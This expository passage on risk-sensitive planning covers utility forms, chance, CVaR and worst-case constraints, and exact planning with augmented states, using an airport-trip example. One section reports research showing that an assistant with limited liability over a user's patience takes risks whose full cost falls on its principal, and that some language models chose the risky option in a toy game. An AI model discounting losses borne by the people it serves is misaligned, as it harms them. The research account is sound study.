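The drawback of a target is that it makes an agent gamble once it has fallen behind. A total of 61 minutes has the same utility as one of 100, so after a slow first leg the agent loses no utility by risking a jam on the motorway. It gives up a certain 70-minute trip and accepts a 10% chance of taking 100 minutes, even though the flight closes after 90. It would make the same choice even if the chance of a jam were 99%.

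This behaviour is sometimes right. Koenig and Simmons describe a robot competition in which only first place counts, so the designer of a slightly slow robot should want it to take chances. But for a traveller with a plane to catch, a target of 60 minutes misrepresents what they want.

A soft deadline gives partial credit for being late, up to a point D:

U(w) = 1 if w ≥ K; (w − D) / (K − D) if D ≤ w < K; 0 if w < D

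With K = −60 and D = −90, a 70-minute trip has a utility of 0.67. After a slow first leg, the motorway is still better, at 0.90, but the agent would now switch to local roads if the chance of a jam rose above one third.

Partial credit weakens the incentive to gamble but doesn't remove it, because every total below D is still equally bad. Ermon and colleagues saw this when they tried a soft deadline on their road network, with full credit up to 3,100 units of time, none after 3,300 and a worst-case limit of 3,843. Arrival by the deadline became much more likely, but the results also showed a spike of trips at around 3,800 units, just inside the limit.

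A target is easy to understand, but planning for one requires tracking the accumulated reward. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues suggest a compromise that avoids this but somewhat lowers the probability of meeting the target. The planner computes the short list of policies that are optimal for some exponential utility function, then selects one using a bound on the probability of missing the target. On the airport trip, the list contains only the two policies that each always take one route, so the best available probability of meeting the target is 0.90 instead of 0.95.

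### One-switch utility

Exponential utility is convenient, but it implies that a billionaire and a pauper with the same λ would accept exactly the same gambles. Liu and Koenig (2008), in *An Exact Algorithm for Solving MDPs under Risk-Sensitive Planning Objectives*, think this is often unrealistic. They use a form that adds a linear and an exponential term:

U(w) = w − Dγ^w, with D > 0 and 0 < γ < 1

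(D here is a weight, not the end of a soft deadline.) A planner with this function is always risk-averse but becomes almost risk-neutral as w grows, because the exponential term fades. The function is called "one-switch" because the planner's preference between any two gambles changes at most once as its wealth rises. Linear and exponential functions are "zero-switch" because wealth never changes the preference.

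In their example, a quiz-show contestant can leave with $500,000 or guess between two equally likely answers. A correct guess wins $1,000,000 and a wrong one leaves $32,000, so guessing is worth $516,000 on average. A linear planner always guesses, and an exponential one with γ = 0.999999 always leaves. A one-switch planner with the same γ and D = 1,000,000 guesses only if its initial wealth is above about $1.35 million.

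Costs reduce wealth over a sequence of decisions, so the planner has to track them. Liu and Koenig illustrate this with a house full of termites. The owner can treat it for $100 with a 25% chance of success, hire a professional for $1,000 with a 95% chance, or buy a termite-free house at a net cost of $10,000. For a very risk-averse one-switch owner, the best policy that ignores past spending is to buy the termite-free house at once, with an expected utility of about −21,000. Trying the $100 treatment up to twice, then buying if both attempts fail, is better, at about −17,000. Repeating the treatment until it works has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the owner has to keep count of the attempts.

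On the airport trip, a one-switch planner becomes more cautious the later it is. For example, if it minimises the average of m + 2 exp(0.06m), it chooses the motorway when the first leg takes less than about 27 minutes and local roads otherwise. The table compares the forms.

| Utility function | After a 20-minute first leg | After a 40-minute first leg |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Motorway | Motorway |
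| Exponential, λ = 0.050 | Motorway | Motorway |
| Exponential, λ = 0.051 | Local roads | Local roads |
| Minutes used, cubed | Motorway | Motorway |
| Minutes used, fourth power | Local roads | Motorway |
| Target of 60 minutes | Local roads | Motorway |
| Soft deadline, 60 to 90 minutes | Local roads | Motorway |
| Minutes left out of 110, α = 2 | Motorway | Local roads |
| One-switch | Motorway | Local roads |

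### The error of applying utility to each step

Planning software usually accepts a reward for each step and maximises the average total. Applying U to each step's reward does not make the software maximise the average utility of the total, because U(x + y) generally differs from U(x) + U(y). Koenig and Simmons suspected that researchers had neglected risk partly because they assumed it would.

Suppose the planner should minimise the average of the cube of the total travel time. The correct calculation cubes the time for the whole trip, while the shortcut cubes the time for each leg separately. The first leg is over when the agent reaches the junction, so under the shortcut only the second leg affects its choice there.

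| Expected disutility | Motorway | Local roads |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trip cubed, after 20 minutes | 108,800 | 125,000 |
| Whole trip cubed, after 40 minutes | 294,400 | 343,000 |
| Second leg cubed on its own | 28,800 | 27,000 |

The motorway is best in both correct comparisons, but the shortcut picks local roads because it evaluates the gamble on a part of the curve where the planner is much more cautious. For minutes cubed, the Arrow–Pratt measure A is 2/m. Whole trips take at least 40 minutes, so A is at most 0.05, just below the level at which an exponential planner leaves the motorway. The shortcut evaluates the second leg alone, which can take as little as 20 minutes, and A is then 0.1.

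The shortcut also makes the result depend on how the designer divides the trip into steps. If the model recorded time in ten-minute steps, every step would have the same disutility of 1,000. The motorway would then score 2,400 on average and local roads 3,000, so the planner would be risk-neutral and pick the motorway.

Koenig and Simmons give the example of a risk-seeking agent with utility function U(c) = −√(−c) for negative totals c. The agent chooses between a sure loss of 0.48 and an even chance of losing 0.10 or 1.00. If it has already lost 0.10, the gamble has the higher expected utility (−0.75 against −0.76). If it has already lost 1.00, the sure loss has the higher expected utility (−1.22 against −1.23). A planner that applied U only to the new loss would gamble in both cases.

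Choosing different step rewards cannot fix this in general. Markovian rewards depend only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate prove that if two such reward functions rank all conceivable courses of events the same way, the total under one must be a linear function of the total under the other. So no Markovian reward can reproduce an exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility of the original total. The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which holds in nearly all applications.

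This result covers even exponential utility, whose best policy needs no memory, because it concerns whether a reward ranks all policies in the same order as the utility. Having the same best policy is a weaker requirement. A designer who already knows that local roads are best can reward the agent for taking them. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

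Tree-shaped problems, in which the agent can reach each state by only one history, are an exception. The airport trip would have this shape if the model had separate states for "junction after 20 minutes" and "junction after 40 minutes".

Another approach is to change the transition probabilities as well as the rewards. *Risk-Sensitive Planning with Probabilistic Decision Graphs* (Koenig and Simmons, 1994) uses this to turn problems with exponential utility into equivalent risk-neutral ones. For a risk-seeking agent with U(w) = γ^w and γ > 1, each step of cost c multiplies the expected utility by γ^(−c), which is less than 1. The planner can multiply the step's transition probabilities by this factor and treat the remaining probability as a chance of failure. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to maximising the probability of reaching the goal, which many planners could already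 do. For a risk-averse agent, the factors are greater than 1, so they can't be treated as probabilities.

### Finding out a person's utility function

After choosing a form for the utility function, the designer has to set its numerical values. The classic method gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. For a sure outcome in between, the designer then finds the probability p that makes it exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. This p is the utility of the sure outcome.

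For the airport trip, the designer could ask the traveller what chance of a 40-minute trip, with a 100-minute trip otherwise, would be as good as a certain 70 minutes. A traveller who minds every minute equally will answer 0.5, and one with λ = 0.05 will answer about 0.82, which is also about where the preferred route changes. A traveller who answered 0.80 would get the motorway and one who answered 0.84 would get local roads, but few people can judge probabilities that finely.

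Clatterbuck and colleagues review several methods in which people make choices instead of stating probabilities. In a multiple price list by Holt and Laury, people choose in each row between a safe option that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The probability of the higher payment rises from 0.1 in the first row to 1 in the last. A risk-neutral person switches to the risky option in the fifth row, while someone with a square-root utility function, like Kate in the restaurant example, switches in the seventh.

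A travel agent could ask similar questions about flights. One itinerary might take 14 hours with probability 0.4 and 16 hours otherwise, while a second might take 8 hours with probability 0.4 and 20 hours otherwise. Both average 15.2 hours, so a traveller who prefers the first shows some risk aversion.

Price lists take effort, and the order of the rows can influence the answers. Single choices between randomly selected pairs of lotteries are easier to understand, but the designer needs a statistical model to infer an attitude to risk from the choices. The designer can also offer a short ordered menu. One survey asked people to imagine winning €100,000 and say how much they would put into an investment that was equally likely to double or halve in two years.

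All these methods normally use imaginary stakes, but there is good evidence that people are more risk-averse when the money is real. Holt and Laury found this effect, and also found that participants became more cautious as real stakes rose, while the size of imaginary stakes made little difference. An agent fitted to imaginary choices would therefore tend to take too much risk, especially when a lot is at stake.

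The methods also give conflicting results. People typically ask for much more to sell a bet than they would pay to buy it, so the same person looks more cautious as a buyer than as a seller. Holt and Laury's review of the literature found that even the ranking of people from most to least cautious depends on the method, so a designer can't correct for the method by shifting everyone's score by the same amount. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on hypothetical lotteries to calibrate agents.

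Memories of particular trips are unreliable, but answers to a general question about risk are more informative than one might expect. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked roughly 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks, and the answers predicted behaviour in experiments with real money. Attitudes in different areas of life, such as driving, health and finance, correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor explained about 60% of the variation. The same person may still leave little time to catch a flight but be very careful with a pension.

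Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore propose starting with a question answered on a scale from 0 to 10 and using the answer to sort users into five broad classes. In their example, the most cautious class arrives six hours before an international flight, the middle class three hours before and the boldest class one hour before. The agent would then adjust to the user's behaviour separately in each area. This seems a sensible response to the evidence, but the link between scores and arrival times would need testing.

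Inferring a user's attitude to risk from observed behaviour avoids imaginary stakes. An investment agent could study its user's trades, but a record of trades seldom shows which alternatives the user considered, so the agent may infer preferences the user never had. Imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy demonstrations, also relies on incomplete data. Good demonstrations are scarce, and if they include only successes, the agent won't learn how to recover from a bad start.

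The theorem about Markovian rewards also creates a problem for methods that infer a reward function from people's choices. Skalse and Abate point out that most of these methods assume a Markovian reward. If the person is risk-averse about the total, that assumption is wrong, and more data will not correct it. On the airport trip, a traveller with a 60-minute target sometimes takes the motorway from the junction and sometimes local roads, depending on the length of the first leg. A method that ignores that length would treat these choices as indecision.

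### The Allais pattern and risk-weighted utility

Some preferences do not fit any utility function. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953, using two pairs of bets:

| Bet | $0 | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| D | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, most people prefer A to B and D to C. With amounts in millions, a preference for A over B requires:

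0.11 U(1) > 0.10 U(5) + 0.01 U(0)

A preference for D over C requires the opposite inequality. No utility function, however concave, satisfies both inequalities, so a planner that maximises expected utility cannot reproduce the common pattern.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility can. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

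REU = u₁ + Σ r(P(at least outcome i)) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), summing over i = 2 to n

The outcomes are ordered from worst to best. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less. Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Then A scores 1 and B scores 0.99, while C scores 0.012 and D scores 0.020, which matches the common choices of A over B and D over C. In this theory, the utility function describes how much someone values the outcomes, and r describes their attitude to risk.

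Defenders of expected utility reply that the common pattern is a mistake. Imagine that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the bets. On 89 of the tickets, A and B both pay $1 million, and C and D both pay nothing, so these tickets give no reason to prefer either bet in a pair. On the other 11 tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

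A defender of Buchak's view can answer that this argument considers tickets one at a time, while A appeals to people because it guarantees a million on all of them. Defenders of expected utility can also reply that winning nothing feels worse after turning down a certain million, so the $0 in B is a worse outcome than the $0 in D. This makes the theory consistent with people's preferences, but a planner could then no longer calculate utility from the total reward alone.

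For an agent that acts step by step, the most practical objection to risk-weighted utility is that it can make the agent abandon its own plan. With r(p) = p² and utility linear in minutes, the best policy before leaving home is to take local roads after a quick first leg and the motorway after a slow one, which is as good as a certain trip of 61.4 minutes. Always taking the motorway is slightly worse, at 61.7. But when the agent reconsiders at the junction after a quick first leg, the motorway is as good as a certain total of 47.6 minutes, compared with 50 for local roads. So it takes the motorway and ends up following the policy it had ranked lower.

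The agent can avoid this reversal by committing to the plan it made at home, but then at the junction it has to take a route that its rule ranks lower. An expected-utility planner that keeps track of the minutes already spent never has this conflict, because its best choice at the junction is always part of its best plan from home.

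## Choosing the kind of guarantee and counting its cost

Someone who wants to rule out a bad outcome or keep it rare has to choose a limit as well as a utility function. The common limits differ in what they allow, and the stricter ones can have substantial drawbacks.

### Five limits, from weak to strong

Let T be the total cost of a run and let B be the budget. For the airport trip, T is the travel time in minutes (so w = −T), and B = 90 because the traveller's flight closes after 90 minutes.

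The weakest limit applies to the expected cost:

E[T] ≤ B

The always-motorway policy averages 54 minutes and easily meets the limit on average travel time, although one trip in twenty takes 100 minutes and misses the flight. Ermon and colleagues call this kind of limit only a mild restriction, because it holds on average and not in each run. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) warn in *WCSAC* that it can be hazardous because it ignores the tail of the distribution, where the rare bad outcomes are.

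Tightening a limit on the average can make the worst case worse. Of the four deterministic policies for the trip, always taking local roads has the longest average (60 minutes) but the shortest worst case (70 minutes). Lowering the limit B to 58 rules that policy out, and lowering it to 54 leaves only the always-motorway policy.

A limit on the probability of failure, or chance constraint, counts the bad runs:

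P(T > B) ≤ δ

With δ = 0.05, the always-motorway policy just passes. Finance uses an equivalent measure called value at risk, the smallest t for which P(T ≤ t) reaches a chosen level (Xia and Pan, 2025, *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*). At the 95% level, the always-motorway policy has a value at risk of 80 minutes. Such a limit can help a traveller avoid a very long journey, as Moldovan and Abbeel show for flights from Louisiana to Puerto Rico in *Risk Aversion in Markov Decision Processes via Near-Optimal Chernoff Bounds*. The route with the shortest average time, 12 hours 21 minutes, had an 8% chance of taking 22 hours, while another took less than 16 hours 19 minutes with 99% probability.

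A chance constraint limits the probability of failure but not its severity. With δ = 0.1, the always-motorway policy would satisfy the constraint even if the motorway jam lasted 600 minutes instead of 60, although one trip in ten would then take more than ten hours.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size of the failures into account by averaging over the worst fraction δ of cases:

CVaR(T) = min over z of { z + E[max(T − z, 0)] / δ } ≤ B

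In the worst 10% of always-motorway trips, half take 80 minutes and half take 100. The average is 90, so the policy passes even though some travellers miss their flight. With a 600-minute jam, the average would be well above 90 and the policy would fail. CVaR is never below the ordinary average or the value at risk, so for the same B and δ it is at least as strict as both previous limits. At δ = 0.05, CVaR equals the 100-minute worst case. In general, a CVaR limit becomes a worst-case limit once δ is no larger than the probability of the worst outcome.

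A worst-case limit allows no failures in the model at all:

P(T ≤ B) = 1

Two of the four policies meet it: always taking local roads, and taking the motorway only after a quick start. But a limit on the final total doesn't prevent the running total from exceeding that limit along the way. Suppose a car has a 50-litre tank and its route uses 60 litres before reaching a station that adds 30. The final total is a net 30 litres, which is within the budget, but the car would have run out of fuel before reaching the station.

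An anytime constraint applies the budget to the running total Tₖ after every step k:

P(Tₖ ≤ B for every k) = 1

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) uses fuel as an example and treats refuelling as a negative cost. On the airport trip, time only accumulates, so the anytime constraint is equivalent to the limit on the final total.

A condition that holds with probability one can still fail in some possible course of events if the number of steps has no bound. In the commuting example from Randour and colleagues, a late train arrives within the next three minutes with probability 0.9, and if it doesn't, the same odds apply again. A commuter who keeps waiting therefore reaches work with probability one. *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (2016) points out that a strict worst-case guarantee still rejects this plan, because an endless delay is possible.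 The delay also has a positive probability of exceeding any fixed time limit.

### Using a weaker limit in place of a stronger one

McMahan and Zhu prove that policies designed to satisfy limits on averages or probabilities can violate an anytime constraint by any amount. These limits are therefore unreliable substitutes for an anytime constraint, though a designer may be tempted to use them because they are more familiar.

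Their example has two steps. The first costs 0 or B with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second, the agent can spend B to earn a reward x, or do nothing. A policy that respects the anytime constraint spends B only if the first step cost 0, and earns x/2 on average. Under a limit on expected cost, the agent can ignore the first step's cost and spend B with probability 1/2. This policy also earns x/2 on average, and its expected cost is exactly B, but a quarter of its runs cost 2B.

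McMahan and Zhu produce larger overruns by raising the first cost above B, but then no policy could have met the constraint. The airport trip can produce large overruns even when some policy meets the constraint. Suppose the jam has a probability of only 0.01 but lasts 4,000 minutes, and the planner maximises the probability of arriving within 60 minutes, subject to an average of at most 90. The planner takes the motorway only after a slow start. It then arrives on time with probability 0.995 and averages about 75 minutes, but one trip in 200 takes 4,040 minutes. Making the jam ten times rarer and ten times longer hardly changes the average, so the overrun can be as large as one likes, even though always taking local roads would have avoided it.

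Giving the planner a smaller budget can stop the overruns, but it can be arbitrarily wasteful. In the two-step example, the overruns stop only when the expected-cost limit falls to B/2. The agent then spends nothing in the second step and earns nothing, while the best safe policy earns x/2, where x can be any size.

A smaller budget doesn't make the chance constraint work any better in this example. Once a run has exceeded the budget, exceeding it further doesn't count as a worse failure, so the agent has no reason to limit the overrun. It can therefore act most recklessly just after something has gone wrong.

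### Planning for the worst case alone

Max–min planning drops the average altogether and picks the policy with the best worst case. It can work backwards from the end of the task:

V(s) = max over a of min over s′ of [ r + V(s′) ]

The minimum is taken over every s′ that has positive probability after action a. At the junction, the worst case is −60 on the motorway and −30 on local roads, so V is −30 there and −70 at home. Ermon and colleagues note that max–min planning amounts to finding the tightest limit that any policy can meet.

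This caution can worsen the average outcome. In an example from Randour and colleagues, a commuter can always cycle to work in 45 minutes, which is the max–min choice, while driving averages 33 minutes but can take 71. If the commuter only needs to arrive within 60 minutes every time, a better plan is to try the train and, after three delays in a row, go home and cycle. This plan never takes more than 58 minutes and averages about 37. The 60-minute guarantee therefore adds about four minutes to the driving average, compared with twelve for max–min planning. *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2013) introduced the general problem of combining a worst-case guarantee with a good average.

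Max–min planning can also leave an agent with no basis for a choice. Moldovan and Abbeel built a grid world in which some squares are traps, and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.93 and in each of the seven other directions with probability 0.01. Because any action might eventually lead to a trap, the max–min policy acts at random. A planner that maximised expected utility under a limit it could meet would still head for the goal.

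Pessimism has another drawback when gathering information uses resources. *Sensor Planning with Non-linear Utility Functions* (1999) found that more pessimistic planners tend to use their sensors more often.

Heger proposed a softer version in 1994, the α-value criterion. As Ermon and colleagues describe it, the planner ignores outcomes with a probability below α, so α = 0 gives ordinary max–min planning. On the airport trip with α = 0.06, the policy that takes the motorway only after a slow start counts as having a worst case of 60 minutes, because its 100-minute trips have a probability of only 0.05. It therefore ranks above local roads, whose worst case is 70 minutes.

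This solves the problem of absurdly rare events but gives up the guarantee. The ignored risks also accumulate. If each trip has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a million independent trips is about 63%.

### Why extreme risk aversion is not a guarantee

Exponential utility looks like another way to reach max–min planning, because the designer can simply keep raising λ. In minutes, the certainty equivalent of a policy is:

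CE(λ) = (1/λ) ln E[exp(λT)]

If the longest possible trip takes M minutes and has probability p, then:

M − ln(1/p)/λ ≤ CE(λ) ≤ M

The upper bound holds because no trip is longer than M. The lower bound holds because the longest trip alone contributes p·exp(λM) to the average. As λ grows, both bounds converge to M. The always-motorway policy is as bad as a trip that always takes about 62 minutes at λ = 0.05, 97 minutes at λ = 1 and 100 minutes in the limit. Coraluppi and Marcus show the same limit for MDPs in general.

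At any finite λ, however, probabilities still matter. If the motorway jams with probability q, the exponential planner takes the motorway whenever:

q < 1 / (1 + y + y² + y³), where y = exp(10λ)

The right-hand side is always positive, so the planner will always risk a jam that is rare enough. The threshold is about 3% at λ = 0.1, 0.2% at λ = 0.2 and one in ten trillion at λ = 1.

In a fixed model with finitely many policies, a large enough λ selects a policy with the best worst case. For the airport trip, any λ above 0.0507 is enough, but if the probability of a jam were 0.001, λ would have to exceed about 0.227. So the designer would have to know the probabilities to know whether the policy was safe, whereas checking a worst-case limit only requires knowing which outcomes are possible.

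What a finite λ can provide is a probability bound. Moldovan and Abbeel choose a failure probability δ and minimise:

C(δ) = min over λ > 0 of { CE(λ) + ln(1/δ)/λ }

The total cost then reaches C(δ) with probability at most δ. At δ = 1 this reduces to minimising the average, and as δ approaches 0 it becomes max–min planning. For the always-motorway policy with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 95.5 minutes, so at most one trip in ten takes that long. (The true figure is one in twenty.)

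Exponential utility can also miss the most useful policy. Taking the motorway only after a quick start averages 57 minutes and never takes more than 80, so the traveller always catches the flight and is three minutes faster on average than on local roads. No λ makes this the only optimal policy, because the exponential planner's choice at the junction doesn't depend on how long the first leg took. Minimising the average time under a 90-minute limit finds it.

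Coraluppi and Marcus show that this holds generally. They call a policy efficient if no other policy improves the average or the worst case without worsening the other. Minimising the average under a worst-case limit has two properties that exponential utility lacks: every efficient policy can be found by choosing the right limit, and loosening the limit never makes the average worse.

### The price on the airport trip

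The same guarantee can reduce a planner's performance by very different amounts, depending on the utility function. The table compares a planner that minimises average time with one that maximises the probability of arriving within 60 minutes.

| Limit on every trip | Best average time | Best chance of arriving within 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 minutes | 0.95 |
| 90 minutes | 57 minutes | 0.50 |
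| 75 minutes | 60 minutes | 0.50 |
| 65 minutes | No feasible policy | No feasible policy |

With a limit of 80 minutes, the best chance of meeting the 60-minute target is also 0.50. After a slow start, the limit rules out the motorway, because the trip could take 100 minutes that way. Local roads would take 70 minutes in total and miss the target. After a quick start, local roads meet the target, so it doesn't matter whether a trip of exactly 80 minutes counts as a breach.

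Guaranteeing that the traveller catches the flight adds three minutes to the average trip when the planner minimises average travel time. If the planner instead maximises the chance of arriving within 60 minutes, the guarantee lowers that chance by 45 percentage points. Over 100 trips, the traveller would on average miss five fewer flights but arrive within the hour 45 fewer times, or nine fewer for each missed flight avoided. The guarantee is then worthwhile only if missing the flight is more than nine times as bad as arriving after 70 minutes instead of 60, which is probably true for most air travellers.

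A chance constraint would let the traveller buy part of the guarantee. After a slow start, the agent could choose at random between the motorway and local roads, with the odds set so that it misses the flight with probability δ overall. For δ up to 0.05, the chance of arriving within 60 minutes is then:

0.5 + 9δ

Accepting a 1% risk of missing the flight raises the chance of meeting the target from 50% to 59%. Random choices help here because they let the agent take part of a risk that a deterministic policy must take in full or not at all. McMahan and Zhu prove that under an anytime constraint, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any randomized one.

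Under a worst-case limit, by contrast, the best achievable value changes in jumps. The traveller's best chance of meeting the target falls from 0.95 to 0.50 when the limit drops from 100 minutes to 99. A small change in travel time can have the same effect. Under a 100-minute limit, a jam of 61 minutes instead of 60 rules out the motorway after a slow start.

McMahan and Zhu prove that the optimal value is continuous in the rewards but not in the costs or the budget. In their smallest example, an action with reward x costs exactly the budget B. If the cost rises or the budget falls even slightly, the best achievable value drops from x to 0. So a designer should not set a limit from a single calculation. To see whether a minute's difference matters, the designer can compare several limits on either side of the intended one, as in the table above, or rerun the plan with slightly longer travel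 times.

### Should a limit have absolute priority?

Ermon and colleagues show that a worst-case limit is equivalent to giving every total at or below L a utility of minus infinity, which also simplifies the planning algorithm. Such preferences satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms behind expected utility except continuity, which says that for any lottery ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good.

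Suppose trip A takes 50 minutes, B takes 70 and C takes 100, and the limit is 90 minutes. Any mixture of A and C that includes C, even with a probability of one in a billion, has an expected utility of minus infinity, so it is worse than B. A for certain is better than B, so no mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

One objection to such a preference is that it ignores how unlikely the worst case is. Even if the motorway jammed only once in a billion trips, a planner with a 90-minute limit and a 60-minute target would still refuse it after a slow start, giving up an almost certain success to avoid a negligible risk. Few people make decisions this way. People who drive to an airport for a holiday accept a small chance of a fatal crash, so they trade even death against ordinary goods when the probability is low enough.

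An absolute limit also depends on what the modeller leaves out. A breakdown could delay the car on any road, and a model that included one might leave no feasible policy. Every policy would then have a utility of minus infinity, so the planner could not choose between them, even though, as Ermon and colleagues note, some may be much worse than others. A designer can add a fallback rule, such as minimising the probability of a breach. Under this rule, with the unreachable 65-minute limit in the table, the car would take the motorway only after a slow start and would have a 5% chance of breaching the limit.

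The natural alternative is a large but finite penalty, which satisfies all the axioms. Suppose arriving within 60 minutes is worth 1, arriving later but in time for the flight is worth 0, and missing the flight is worth −K. After a slow start, the planner takes the motorway if the probability of a jam is below 1/(K + 1). With K = 9, this threshold is 10%, which is the actual probability of a jam on this trip. With K = 1,000, it is about 0.1%. The designer has to decide how much worse missing the flight is than arriving late, and the planner then accepts any risk of a jam below the resulting threshold.

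On a single fixed model, a large enough K usually produces the same policy as an absolute limit, so the axiom makes little practical difference there. The two approaches diverge when the designer sets the rule before the agent faces many situations with different probabilities.

The best argument for an absolute limit is that it doesn't have to describe anyone's preferences. A company that promises every traveller a seat on their flight has accepted a constraint on what its cars may do, and the traveller can hold it to that promise without agreeing on a value for K. Some limits are also physical, since, as McMahan and Zhu point out, a car can run only on the fuel it actually has, whatever the expected amount.

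An absolute limit also has a practical advantage. A finite penalty protects the traveller only if the estimated probabilities are accurate, and the probabilities of rare events are the hardest to estimate. An absolute limit needs only a correct list of possible outcomes, which is also hard to produce, but an inspector can check it item by item.

These arguments support absolute limits for a few serious failures that the agent can avoid without giving up too much benefit, but they don't justify giving up a large benefit to avoid a remote possibility. The way to tell these cases apart is to compute in advance how much benefit a limit would give up.

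### Agents that stop when their resources run out

A budget can also change an agent's attitude to risk without anyone intending it to. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents whose task ends when their budget reaches zero. The agent starts with a budget b, its rewards and losses change b, and it cannot go into debt. A loss larger than b therefore costs the agent only b:

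counted reward = max(−b, R)

Economists call this limited liability. The counted reward is a convex function of R, flat for large losses and rising after that, so an agent that maximises a simple average can behave as though it were risk-seeking. But an agent that has to stop also loses all its future rewards, which discourages risk-taking.

Their main example is an assistant whose budget is the user's remaining patience. Asking for more detail earns 1 for certain. A moderate answer earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise. An extremely detailed answer earns 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise. The table gives the average reward with and without limited liability when the assistant has a budget of 10 and one round left.

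| Action | Average of the full rewards | Average that the assistant counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 4.5 | 9 |

So the assistant chooses the extreme answer, although the moderate one is better when all losses count. If it has a small budget but many rounds left, it asks for more detail because it has a lot of future reward to protect. If its budget is large enough, it becomes risk-neutral and gives the moderate answer. The same agent with the same objective can look reckless, timid or neutral, depending on its budget and the number of rounds left.

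This makes the agent's incentives differ from those of its principal, the person it acts for. If the extreme answer goes wrong, the principal loses 100, but the agent counts a loss of only 10. The principal may also care about a longer period than the agent plans for, and a short planning horizon makes a poor agent reckless.

Raising the penalty doesn't help, because the agent would still count a loss of 1,000 as 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the principal can instead reward the outcomes of a safer action, if that action shares no possible outcomes with the risky one. In the example, the reward for the neutral outcome of asking for more detail would have to rise from 1 to more than 9. If every other action shares outcomes with the risky one, there may be no reward scheme that works. A longer planning horizon can also make the agent more careful.

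Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave a small version of the problem to five language models. Each model starts with $1 and chooses between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game ends when the money runs out. With three rounds, starting with gold leads to $6.88 on average and starting with silver to $6.50. Three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when told to think for as long as they needed, and silver when told to answer quickly. With ten rounds, these three models chose silver. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which lack extended reasoning, chose silver in both games.

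The researchers present this as an illustration, not a statistical result. The prompt asked for the highest expected return, and gold is the correct first choice in the three-round game, so the test mainly shows that the models could work out the advantage of limited liability. Even that evidence is mixed, because in the ten-round game Gemini 2.5 Pro's calculation for the last round counted the full $10 loss, which a player with $1 would never pay.

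For a designer, the main lesson is to limit the full reward rather than the total the assistant counts. If the assistant counts losses only up to its remaining budget, even a penalty of minus infinity counts as −10, so a guarantee on the counted total doesn't protect the principal. Requiring the full reward to stay above −50 rules out the extreme answer, and the assistant then gives the moderate one, which is also the best for the principal on average.

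## Computing the best policy under a worst-case limit

Once a designer has chosen a utility function and a worst-case limit, the planner has to find the feasible policy with the highest expected utility. The airport trip has only four deterministic policies, few enough to compare by hand, but a real road network has far too many. Ermon and colleagues solve the problem exactly by writing the limit into the utility function, adding the reward accumulated so far to the state, and working backwards from the end of the task.

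### Writing the limit into the utility function

Ermon and colleagues let utility take the value minus infinity:

Û(w) = U(w) if w > L; −∞ if w ≤ L

They call this an extended-value utility function. Like an ordinary utility function, it never decreases as w rises.

A policy's expected utility under Û is finite exactly when the policy meets the limit. The proof needs only the definition of expected utility, as a sum over the totals that can occur:

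E[Û(w) | π] = Σ P(w | π) · Û(w), summing over w in supp(π)

In a finite MDP with a fixed number of steps, this sum has finitely many terms. If the policy meets the limit, every total in its support is above L, so every term is finite and so is the sum. If the policy breaks the limit, some total at or below L has a probability p greater than zero. That term is p × (−∞), which is −∞ however small p is. No other term is plus infinity, so nothing can offset it, and the whole sum is −∞. (Totals with probability zero have to stay out of the sum, because zero times minus infinity is undefined. A computer program has to skip them too.)

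U and Û agree on every total that a feasible policy can produce, so the policy has the same expected utility under both. Replacing U with Û therefore keeps the ranking of the feasible policies and puts every infeasible policy below them. If at least one policy is feasible, a planner that maximises the expected value of Û finds the best feasible policy under U without checking the limit separately.

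An ordinary utility function cannot enforce a worst-case limit in general. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, discuss an objective that scores a policy 1 if its total can never be negative and 0 otherwise. They note that this score is not the expected value of any function with finite values. If it were, adding a tiny chance of a negative total to a safe policy would change the score only slightly, but the score drops from 1 to 0. Assigning negative totals a utility of minus infinity produces such a drop, but it violates the continuity axiom.

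### Adding the accumulated reward to the state

The planner also has to account for the time already spent, which the ordinary state, "at the junction", does not include. Taking the motorway from there could result in a total trip of 100 minutes if the first leg was slow, but at most 80 if it was quick.

Ermon and colleagues show that the agent needs only one number from its history, the accumulated reward w, even though the best action could in principle depend on everything that has happened so far. They replace each state s with an augmented state (s, w), where w starts at 0. An action that led from s to s′ with reward r now leads from (s, w) to (s′, w + r) with the same probability. The agent receives no reward at individual steps, only a single reward of Û(w) at the end.

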